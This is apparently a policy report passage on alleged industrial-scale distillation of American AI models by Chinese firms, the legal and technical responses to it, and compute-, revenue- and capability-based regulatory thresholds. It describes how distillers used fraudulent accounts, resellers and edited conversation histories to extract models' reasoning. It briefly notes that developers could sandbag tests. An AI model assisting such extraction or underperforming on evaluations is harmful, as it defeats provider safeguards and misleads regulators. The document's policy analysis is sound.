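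In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade responses and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

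The White House addressed the issue on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said the government would explore measures against them, but Lawfare pointed out that the memorandum did not commit it to taking any. A State Department cable then named the same three companies that Anthropic had named, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

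On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory. The table combines Anthropic's counts with the agencies' claims, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic, February 2026 | The agencies' allegation, September 2026 |
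|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025; 18 US models used for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement learning data |
| Alibaba | Not named | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 for its Qwen models |
| StepFun | Not named | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
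| Z.AI | Not named | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

These quantities are large for fine-tuning but small for general training. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 65 billion, less than half a per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. The agencies nevertheless called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also objected that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its paper that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

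Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but its post includes none of the underlying records. Anthropic and OpenAI would also gain from action against cheaper competitors. The three agencies' backing makes the accusations more credible, though the agencies probably relied in part on the same companies' logs. Some distillation certainly occurred, because Chinese researchers have described it themselves. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Such papers don't confirm the use of fraudulent accounts.

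### China's answer

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. A spokesman dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The agencies had written only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that Beijing directed them. Reuters found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation, but none that tell companies to distil American models.

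China's Commerce Ministry gave a fuller reply in July, reported in the state-run China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). It argued that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as leading American ones, and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The timing proves little if a developer can redirect its queries to a new model within a day, as MiniMax allegedly did. The second argument, which implies a double standard, is stronger. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But those developers are using weights that the owners published for others to build on, whereas Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

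US and Chinese officials also discussed the issue privately in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

### How much of the catching up it explains

The same official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

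If Chinese developers depend on distillation, they should slow down when American companies block it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, later found some sign of this in November. Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. But Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 that month, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three times its size or more. One late model and one anonymous explanation are thin evidence, and they fit the view that distillation is one of several factors at least as well as they fit Washington's view.

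Distillation weakens the chip controls because it lets a developer get more out of the chips it has. Anthropic cites distillation as a reason to keep the controls. It argues that people who take good Chinese models as proof that the controls have failed overlook the help those models had from American ones, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Moonshot's position gives some support to the claim that chips still matter. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power overseas. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of such access.

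Anthropic also warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards. This matters less for open-weight models, since users can remove their safeguards anyway. Distillation affects misuse more by making capable models available to download sooner.

### Lawsuits, listing and sanctions

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. A company can sue a customer who breaks such terms, but it must first identify that customer. A Chinese developer that buys access from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms, and an American court's judgment is hard to enforce in China.

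A company can bring a trade-secret claim without a contract, but only over information that is secret. An answer that Claude gives to any paying customer hardly qualifies. The hidden reasoning behind the answer is a better candidate. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which could cover the use of fake accounts. But the act expressly permits reverse engineering, and the student model's developer would argue that distillation is reverse engineering. Axios reported that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, calls Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft, but his description does not settle the legal question.

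Congress could get around these difficulties by penalising the conduct directly. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in amended form by 43 votes to 0. As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the querying does any one of the following:

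- gets around access controls or geographic restrictions
- uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the outputs for this purpose

Under the bill, the State Department would publish a list of the attackers. The Commerce Department and other agencies would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which companies may not send American goods or technology without a licence. The president could also freeze the attackers' property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. Foreign networks that knowingly sell prohibited access would be treated the same way, so the bill would reach resellers that a contract claim might miss.

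Entity listing would hurt Alibaba, which has sought advanced American chips, more than it would hurt a start-up that buys few American goods. Sanctions would go further, because they could stop large American cloud companies from signing the agreement they need with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3. But neither penalty would withdraw weights that a developer has already published. The government has also been reluctant to use its powers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, argues that the White House should add specific ways to hold distillers accountable and address the link between distillation and access to chips.

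### Identity checks and shared signals

AI companies can act sooner than courts or sanctions officials because the queries pass through their own systems. Identity checks would stop a developer that signs up under its own name, but they do much less against resellers. Lawfare describes a grey market that gets paying customers in mainland China past phone verification, credit card requirements and live face scans. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation queries with ordinary customers' requests.

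Companies therefore also look for suspicious patterns of use, such as hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis that would look innocent on its own. Sharing signals such as payment details and internet addresses helps when a distiller spreads its requests over several providers, as the agencies say Moonshot did. It fails if some providers don't take part, because the distiller can move its requests to them. The House bill would set up a confidential channel to the Commerce Department, but participation would be voluntary.

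Besides detecting distillation, Anthropic now stops many API users from editing the history of a conversation, because such edits can help them extract a model's reasoning. According to company figures reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's latest defences cut the reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of its detection system's judgements are false alarms. If that rate applies to accounts, a provider with a million honest customers could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. The three agencies suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, so an innocent customer might get worse answers and never find out why.

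### The risk to ordinary developers

Critics of these measures fear they would also restrict legitimate work. Developers use one model's outputs to test another, to generate practice data and to make cheaper versions of their own systems. The House bill partly addresses this concern by excluding training that the teacher model's owner permits. It also covers only closed models with American owners, so anyone could still distill an open-weight model.

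The bill still gives AI companies much of the say over which foreign developers count as attackers, because breaking the companies' terms can be enough. This applies to a start-up in Paris as well as one in Beijing. Officials could infer a developer's purpose from the volume and timing of its queries, but a firm that runs large automated tests might produce a similar pattern. As introduced, the bill includes no procedure for a company to contest its place on the list. Requiring fraud or deliberate evasion as well as a breach of terms would protect most honest developers, but would miss distillers who use accounts in their own names.

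Advocates told Axios that treating distillation as theft could, in practice, also restrict open-weight models that were built independently. The House bill limits this risk because it punishes conduct and does not ban models, but buyers may still avoid any model suspected of being distilled. The developer would find it hard to disprove the suspicion. The internet is full of AI-written text, so a model can pick up another model's phrasing, or even its name, without deliberate distillation. Account records are therefore much better evidence of distillation than a resemblance between two models.

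According to Zhou, a Senate proposal for the annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using listed Chinese models and others substantially derived from them, including by distillation. An American company that had trained its model on Qwen's answers could lose military customers, even though Alibaba lets people download Qwen and build on it.

The AI industry is less divided on distillation than on open weights generally. The July letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends distillation as a widely used technique but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. It calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against them. OpenAI and Google, whose models the agencies list among the targets, signed it. Amodei did not sign for Anthropic, but he endorsed this part of the letter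 and said he had been proposing the same measure. But the two sides have not agreed on which distillation should be unlawful. Anthropic wants the government to deter "industrial-scale" operations, while the letter does not define "unlawful".

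## Thresholds set by training compute and company size

Legislators who want AI developers to test their models or report on them have to decide which developers to cover. Rules that covered every developer would burden thousands of small companies and university groups whose models add no new danger. Legislators therefore look for a simple measure to identify the most capable models, and training compute is the most common choice, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all use it. American legislators usually combine it with the company's revenue or spending.

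These thresholds work reasonably well for the big closed developers but less well for open-weight models. Even Kimi K3 very probably falls below every American threshold.

### Estimating training compute

Anyone who knows how large a model is and how much data its developer trained it on can estimate the training compute:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The model multiplies each parameter it uses by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

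For most large open-weight models, N is much smaller than the advertised number of parameters. Their developers divide the network into many parts, called experts, and only a few experts process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but the earlier estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP uses only the 37 billion that are active for each token. Using the total by mistake would make the estimate 18 times too high.

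A regulator can check the result against the hardware. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done 9.9 × 10^24 operations in that time. The formula therefore implies that they averaged about a third of full speed, which is believable.

Moonshot's earlier model used slightly less training compute than DeepSeek's. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

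Kimi K3 is much larger, with 104 billion active parameters, according to a summary of Moonshot's technical report in the newsletter ArXivIQ. The number of training tokens is less certain. By the same formula, K3 passes 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, barely more than it used for K2. It passes 10^26 only above about 160 trillion.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
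|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K3, if trained on as much data as K2 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just under | No |
| Kimi K3, if trained on about twice as much | 104 billion | 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The table leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out attempts at problems and learns from the successful ones. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six more. Moonshot would have had to train K3 on nearly 100 trillion tokens of its own attempts for reinforcement learning to raise the total from 1.9 × 10^25 operations to 10^26.

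Under EU law, all three models therefore count as general-purpose AI, for which the European Commission's rough minimum is 10^23 FLOP. K3 probably also falls into the stricter "systemic risk" category, which starts at 10^25 FLOP. None of the three reaches the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in American laws and bills.

### The lines in American and European law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example because of its capabilities or number of users. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state.

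American legislators took their higher figure, 10^26 FLOP, from an executive order that Joe Biden signed in 2023. Trump revoked the order, but legislators still use the figure. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. Under SB 53, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" with a few duties, and one that also has high revenue is a "large frontier developer" with more. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much the same pattern.

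In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed bringing this scheme into federal law. Unlike the state laws, their discussion draft covered even ordinary frontier developers only if they had gross revenue of more than $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company with less revenue could therefore have trained a frontier model without having any obligations under the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the proposals, calls this the "Ilya loophole", evidently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

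The two sponsors changed this in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July. The bill has three tiers:

- **Frontier developer:** any company that has trained a model above the compute line, or has started to, whatever its revenue.
- **Large frontier developer:** a frontier developer that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
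- **Very large frontier developer:** a frontier developer that, over the same period, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Each tier adds duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top tier, and only they would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their precautions continuously. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, calls this system of outside assessors the bill's core feature.

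The spending test is hard to avoid through accounting. It counts money for training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation whether a company books it as an expense or an investment, and it includes the company's affiliates. But the sponsors only partly closed the loophole, because a company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A developer that spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the bottom tier.

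The bill's text gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the sponsors meant 10^26. The threshold counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer.

| Law or bill | Compute line (FLOP) | Revenue and spending tests | Who can move the line |
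|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25, plus individual designation | None | The Commission, up or down |
| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | 10^26 | Upper tier: annual revenue above $500 million | The legislature, after yearly advice from officials |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025) | 10^26 | Upper tier: annual revenue above $500 million | The legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed 2026) | 10^26 | Upper tier: a revenue test | The legislature |
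| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | 10^26 | Two upper tiers, each with a revenue and a spending test | Commerce Department officials, upwards only |

The July bill went to committee with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its figures may change. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on frontier models, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, so a developer might have to check its models against state and federal definitions separately.

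### Fine-tuning and the EU's open-source exemption

Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so legislators also have to decide when a person who does so becomes responsible for the result. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

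Few companies will ever use enough compute to exceed the limit when modifying a large model. For an original that took exactly 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. The Shanghai researchers who fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on o1's answers needed about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, if their examples averaged 2,000 tokens. They could have used 350,000 times as much compute and stayed within that limit.

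The rule exempts ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own work, but it also exempts people who remove a model's safeguards, since that takes very little compute. European regulators would have to rely on other laws to act against those people.

The question is less settled in the United States. Under the FRONTIER Act, the compute for a modified model includes "the original training run". Read broadly, this would make a start-up a frontier developer if it briefly fine-tuned an open-weight model that was already above the threshold. On a narrower reading, only compute that the start-up itself used would count. The narrower reading fits the bill's aim of sparing small companies, and California's law also supports it by referring to the computing power that the developer "has used, or intends to use". The issue has mattered little in practice so far because open-weight models have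 been well below 10^26.

The AI Act also exempts open-source models from some requirements. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

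The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so K3 would lose it if its training compute passed 10^25 FLOP. K3 might not qualify anyway. The Commission's guidelines exclude models whose licences require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and Moonshot requires one from larger businesses that sell access to K3. Many other models that their makers call open might also fail to qualify because of their licence terms.

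### Why legislators chose compute

Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, so regulators can ask for precautions while it is still in training. A rule based on test results could apply only once there is a model to test. The AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once they know a model will exceed the compute threshold.

Compute is also expensive enough to separate large developers from small ones. The run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier takes 32,500 H100s for 90 days, or about 70 million chip-hours. It would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. Hardly any university or young company could spend that much by accident. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the same price, which many more companies could afford.

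Compute thresholds are also attractive because compute is hard to disguise. A large training run leaves invoices, electricity bills and chip logs, whereas a developer can influence test results by training a model to do badly or choosing a flattering benchmark.

Training compute still does not measure danger. Defenders of compute thresholds present them as an easy-to-apply first filter for models worth examining closely. Such a filter can tolerate some false alarms, because a harmless model will pass the examination. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody will examine it.

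### Better algorithms and a fixed line

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as developers find better methods. Moonshot says that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2 did. If that holds at larger scales, a developer could now use 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model that once took 10^26. After another improvement of the same size, 1.6 × 10^25 would be enough. The size of the drop is uncertain, because Moonshot has an interest in the claim and a gain in general performance need not mean an equal gain in dangerous abilities.

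Chips are also getting cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross any fixed threshold. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that critics of SB 1047 predicted both problems. The critics expected the threshold to cover routine work but miss smaller models that reached worrying abilities through efficient training.

The FRONTIER Act deals with only one of these problems. Every two years officials would consider whether to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but they could not lower them. They would also have to take account of advances in algorithms, even though those advances are the main reason to lower the compute threshold. The restriction protects small companies from officials who want to extend the law. Congress could still lower the threshold, but the law would lag behind advances in algorithms until it did.

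Other bills have divided this power differently. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general replace the compute threshold with a test based on cost, benchmarks or company size. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

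Defenders of fixed thresholds reply that the leading developers also adopt better algorithms and use the savings to train stronger models. The most capable models therefore remain above the threshold, and new dangers should appear there first. By the time a model below the threshold catches up, regulators will know what to look for. This argument is good for closed models but weaker for open-weight ones, because a closed model that reaches a dangerous ability first usually has filters and account checks around it. The open-weight model that matches it six months later may be the first that criminals can use freely.

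### Distillation and compute spent at use

A distilled model can also have strong abilities while staying below a compute threshold, because its developer doesn't have to train the teacher model. The AI Act's preamble counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds little to the total. If MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges with Claude produced 65 billion tokens, and the teacher used 100 billion parameters per token, generating them would have taken about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

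New York's legislature tried a more direct solution in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A regulator would first have to prove that the model was distilled, which is difficult without records of the accounts that used the frontier model.

Training-compute thresholds also leave out what happens after release. Many recent models do better on hard problems when they write out more reasoning before answering, and K3 launched with its thinking effort set to maximum. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot separates compute spent before deployment, on larger models and more data, from compute spent afterwards, on reasoning, reinforcement learning and long tasks. Open-weight developers have advanced much faster on the second kind in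 the past two years. The FRONTIER Act draws the boundary differently because it counts reinforcement learning as training.

Using a model for a single task takes little compute compared with the training thresholds. K3 performs about 2 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens, a fifty-millionth of 10^25. A user can therefore make the model considerably more useful on a hard task by letting it reason for longer, without coming near any legal threshold. Defenders of the thresholds can argue that extra reasoning only brings out abilities the model gained in training, so evaluators should deal with it in testing, by giving the model a generous allowance of tokens and seeing what it does. That works for models above the threshold, but nobody is required to run such a test on a model below it.

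### Disputes over the count

Outsiders often lack the figures they need for the formula. Before Moonshot published its technical report, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that K3 had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the later figure of 104 billion. With 30 trillion training tokens, the lower figure puts K3's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, and the higher figure puts it at almost twice the threshold.

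Financial records don't settle the question either. Epoch AI had only partial accounts for MiniMax and Z.AI when it compared developers' total spending on research computing with their spending on final training runs. It also had to match each period's spending to the models released a quarter later and make further assumptions to convert FLOP into dollars.

Even a developer with complete records must decide which computation to count towards a training compute threshold. It may have abandoned a run halfway, trained a small model to test an idea, or generated ten answers for every one it kept for training. Unless officials specify which of these count, two honest companies could report quite different totals for the same work, and a dishonest company could choose the definition that leaves it just below the threshold.

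These disputes matter less when a model is far from a threshold. Doubling the estimate for K3 changes its status in Europe but not in the United States, where it would still need about five times as much compute to reach the threshold. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid the rules would give up some performance, and the leading companies have strong commercial reasons not to do so.

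### Open-weight developers with little revenue

Revenue is a poor guide to how widely people use an open-weight model. When other companies host Moonshot's K3, customers' payments count as those companies' revenue, and Moonshot's share depends on its licence and contracts. People who run the model on their own servers may pay Moonshot nothing. A start-up's model could be used around the world while the start-up's revenue stayed below a $500 million threshold.

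A threshold based on user numbers has the same weakness. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House adviser, drafted a statute with a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States. It counts only people who log in to the developer's system or call its API, so it misses anyone who downloads the weights and runs them at home.

Supporters of size tests can reply that the tests are meant to match duties to a company's means. An audit that OpenAI can easily afford could ruin a ten-person company. For this reason, the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier has no revenue test. A small developer above the compute threshold would still have to publish a report on its model and disclose serious incidents, but would avoid the expensive duties.

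The bill covers only developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Alibaba earns far more than $5 billion, but the bill does not cover it at any tier if none of its models passes that threshold. Even a covered company's open-weight models can fall below it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activates about 5 billion parameters for each token, so it would need more than 3,000 trillion training tokens to count as a frontier model.

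Lawmakers could base coverage on spending alone. The early New York and Michigan bills applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million in total on training AI models, and Michigan's also required at least $5 million on a single model. This test could cover an established open-weight developer whose individual models stay below 10^26 operations. But DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3 cost only $5.6 million. A company could train 17 models at that price before it reached $100 million, unless the law also counted experiments and failed runs.

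## Thresholds set by what a model can do

Some regulators would rather measure ability directly, because models trained with very different amounts of computation can perform about equally well. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24, about 86 times less. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. The two models score about the same on Epoch's general index of ability: 147.4 for Grok 4 and 148.2 for Kimi K2.5. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only Grok 4, while a capability threshold would treat them alike.

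### From a harm to a score

Anyone who writes a capability threshold has to name a harm, describe the ability that would make it likely, choose tests as proxies for that ability, and decide which results would meet the threshold. That decision can be based on a score or on the judgement of experts who look at all the results together. The big developers have done this in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take at each level of ability.

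Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The harm is a larger volume of attacks than skilled people could carry out by hand. A model could remove these bottlenecks by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the work of finding useful software flaws and writing programs that exploit them.

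OpenAI cannot test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack real companies, so it has used three substitutes: hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications, and simulated networks. A model has to do well on all three to be rated High, but good results do not guarantee that rating. Safety staff weigh the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

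*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes similar tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). One set has 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. The model gets five attempts at each. AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. A regulator could turn this into a threshold by choosing a number of steps and a limit on the computing power a model can use to complete them.

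Biological risks are harder to test because testers can't let volunteers build a weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test for this threshold, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent.

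Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 points either way, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. The trial also measured planning on paper, which is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and released the model with stricter protections.

### Fixed, relative and designated lines

OpenAI and Anthropic both set their thresholds at a fixed level of danger. OpenAI's biology threshold is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools people had in 2021. Keeping that baseline stops many small increases from adding up unnoticed. But a fixed level can go out of date as defences improve. A model is less dangerous once companies have found and repaired the flaws it can exploit.

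A relative threshold compares a model with the best models of the day. The EU's AI Act uses compute as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This kind of threshold does not need updating as AI improves. It suits a government that worries about unknown dangers, since these should appear first in the strongest models.

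A threshold set relative to the frontier suits open-weight models badly, because they nearly always trail the best closed models. A strict version would miss them however dangerous they became. A looser one, such as "within six months of the frontier", would cover the leading open-weight models for now, but it would also exempt a model when a stronger one came out, even though the older model's capabilities had not changed.

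The remaining option is to let an official designate models or set the level. President Trump did this for the federal government's voluntary reviews when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days (until 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*) to develop a classified process for measuring cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision in consultation with the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

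The order sets no figure for compute, revenue or spending. It also does not mention biology, so it would not cover a model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's review of AI policy, notes that the classified benchmarks may interact with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which base their thresholds on computing power. The federal definition could cover a model such as Kimi K3 that those state laws miss.

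Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on it, and gives attackers nothing to learn from. But it also means a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, another law firm's guide, says developers of models with significant cyber abilities should expect to have to ask the government. OpenAI can do that easily, but Moonshot seems very unlikely to ask the NSA.

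The order's definition does not distinguish between open and closed models. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the voluntary framework that followed did not cover open-source models as of August.

### What Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation propose

Anthropic wants mandatory tests for "sufficiently capable" models, whether open or closed, but the phrase doesn't specify how capable. Amodei argues for testing because of the risks of misuse and loss of control, so the phrase most naturally means a fixed level of danger, like the one in Anthropic's own policy. A legislator would still have to choose which tests determine whether a model is covered, and what result is high enough. If "sufficiently capable" meant "close to the frontier" instead, a developer that stayed half a year behind could avoid the mandatory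 tests indefinitely.

In a letter to Trump in May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a Washington advocacy group, argued that any threshold based on a model's characteristics alone could soon be obsolete. A model's abilities now depend partly on how much computing power it gets and on the software around it, which lets it use tools and work through long tasks. ARI therefore suggested basing the threshold on the developer. It would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training, or frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI.

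The group's later plan, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, combines both approaches. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent $100 million on training in the past year. Those developers would have to write capability thresholds for five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
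- offensive cyber ability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

ARI calls compute "an imperfect proxy for capability" and wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capability, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Until then, the plan would not cover an open-weight developer whose models stay below 10^26 FLOP, however capable they are.

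ARI also complains that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, officials are already applying an unpublished capability threshold.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A closed model that crosses a capability threshold gives advance warning of what open-weight models will be able to do. The length of that warning depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which researchers measure in several ways.

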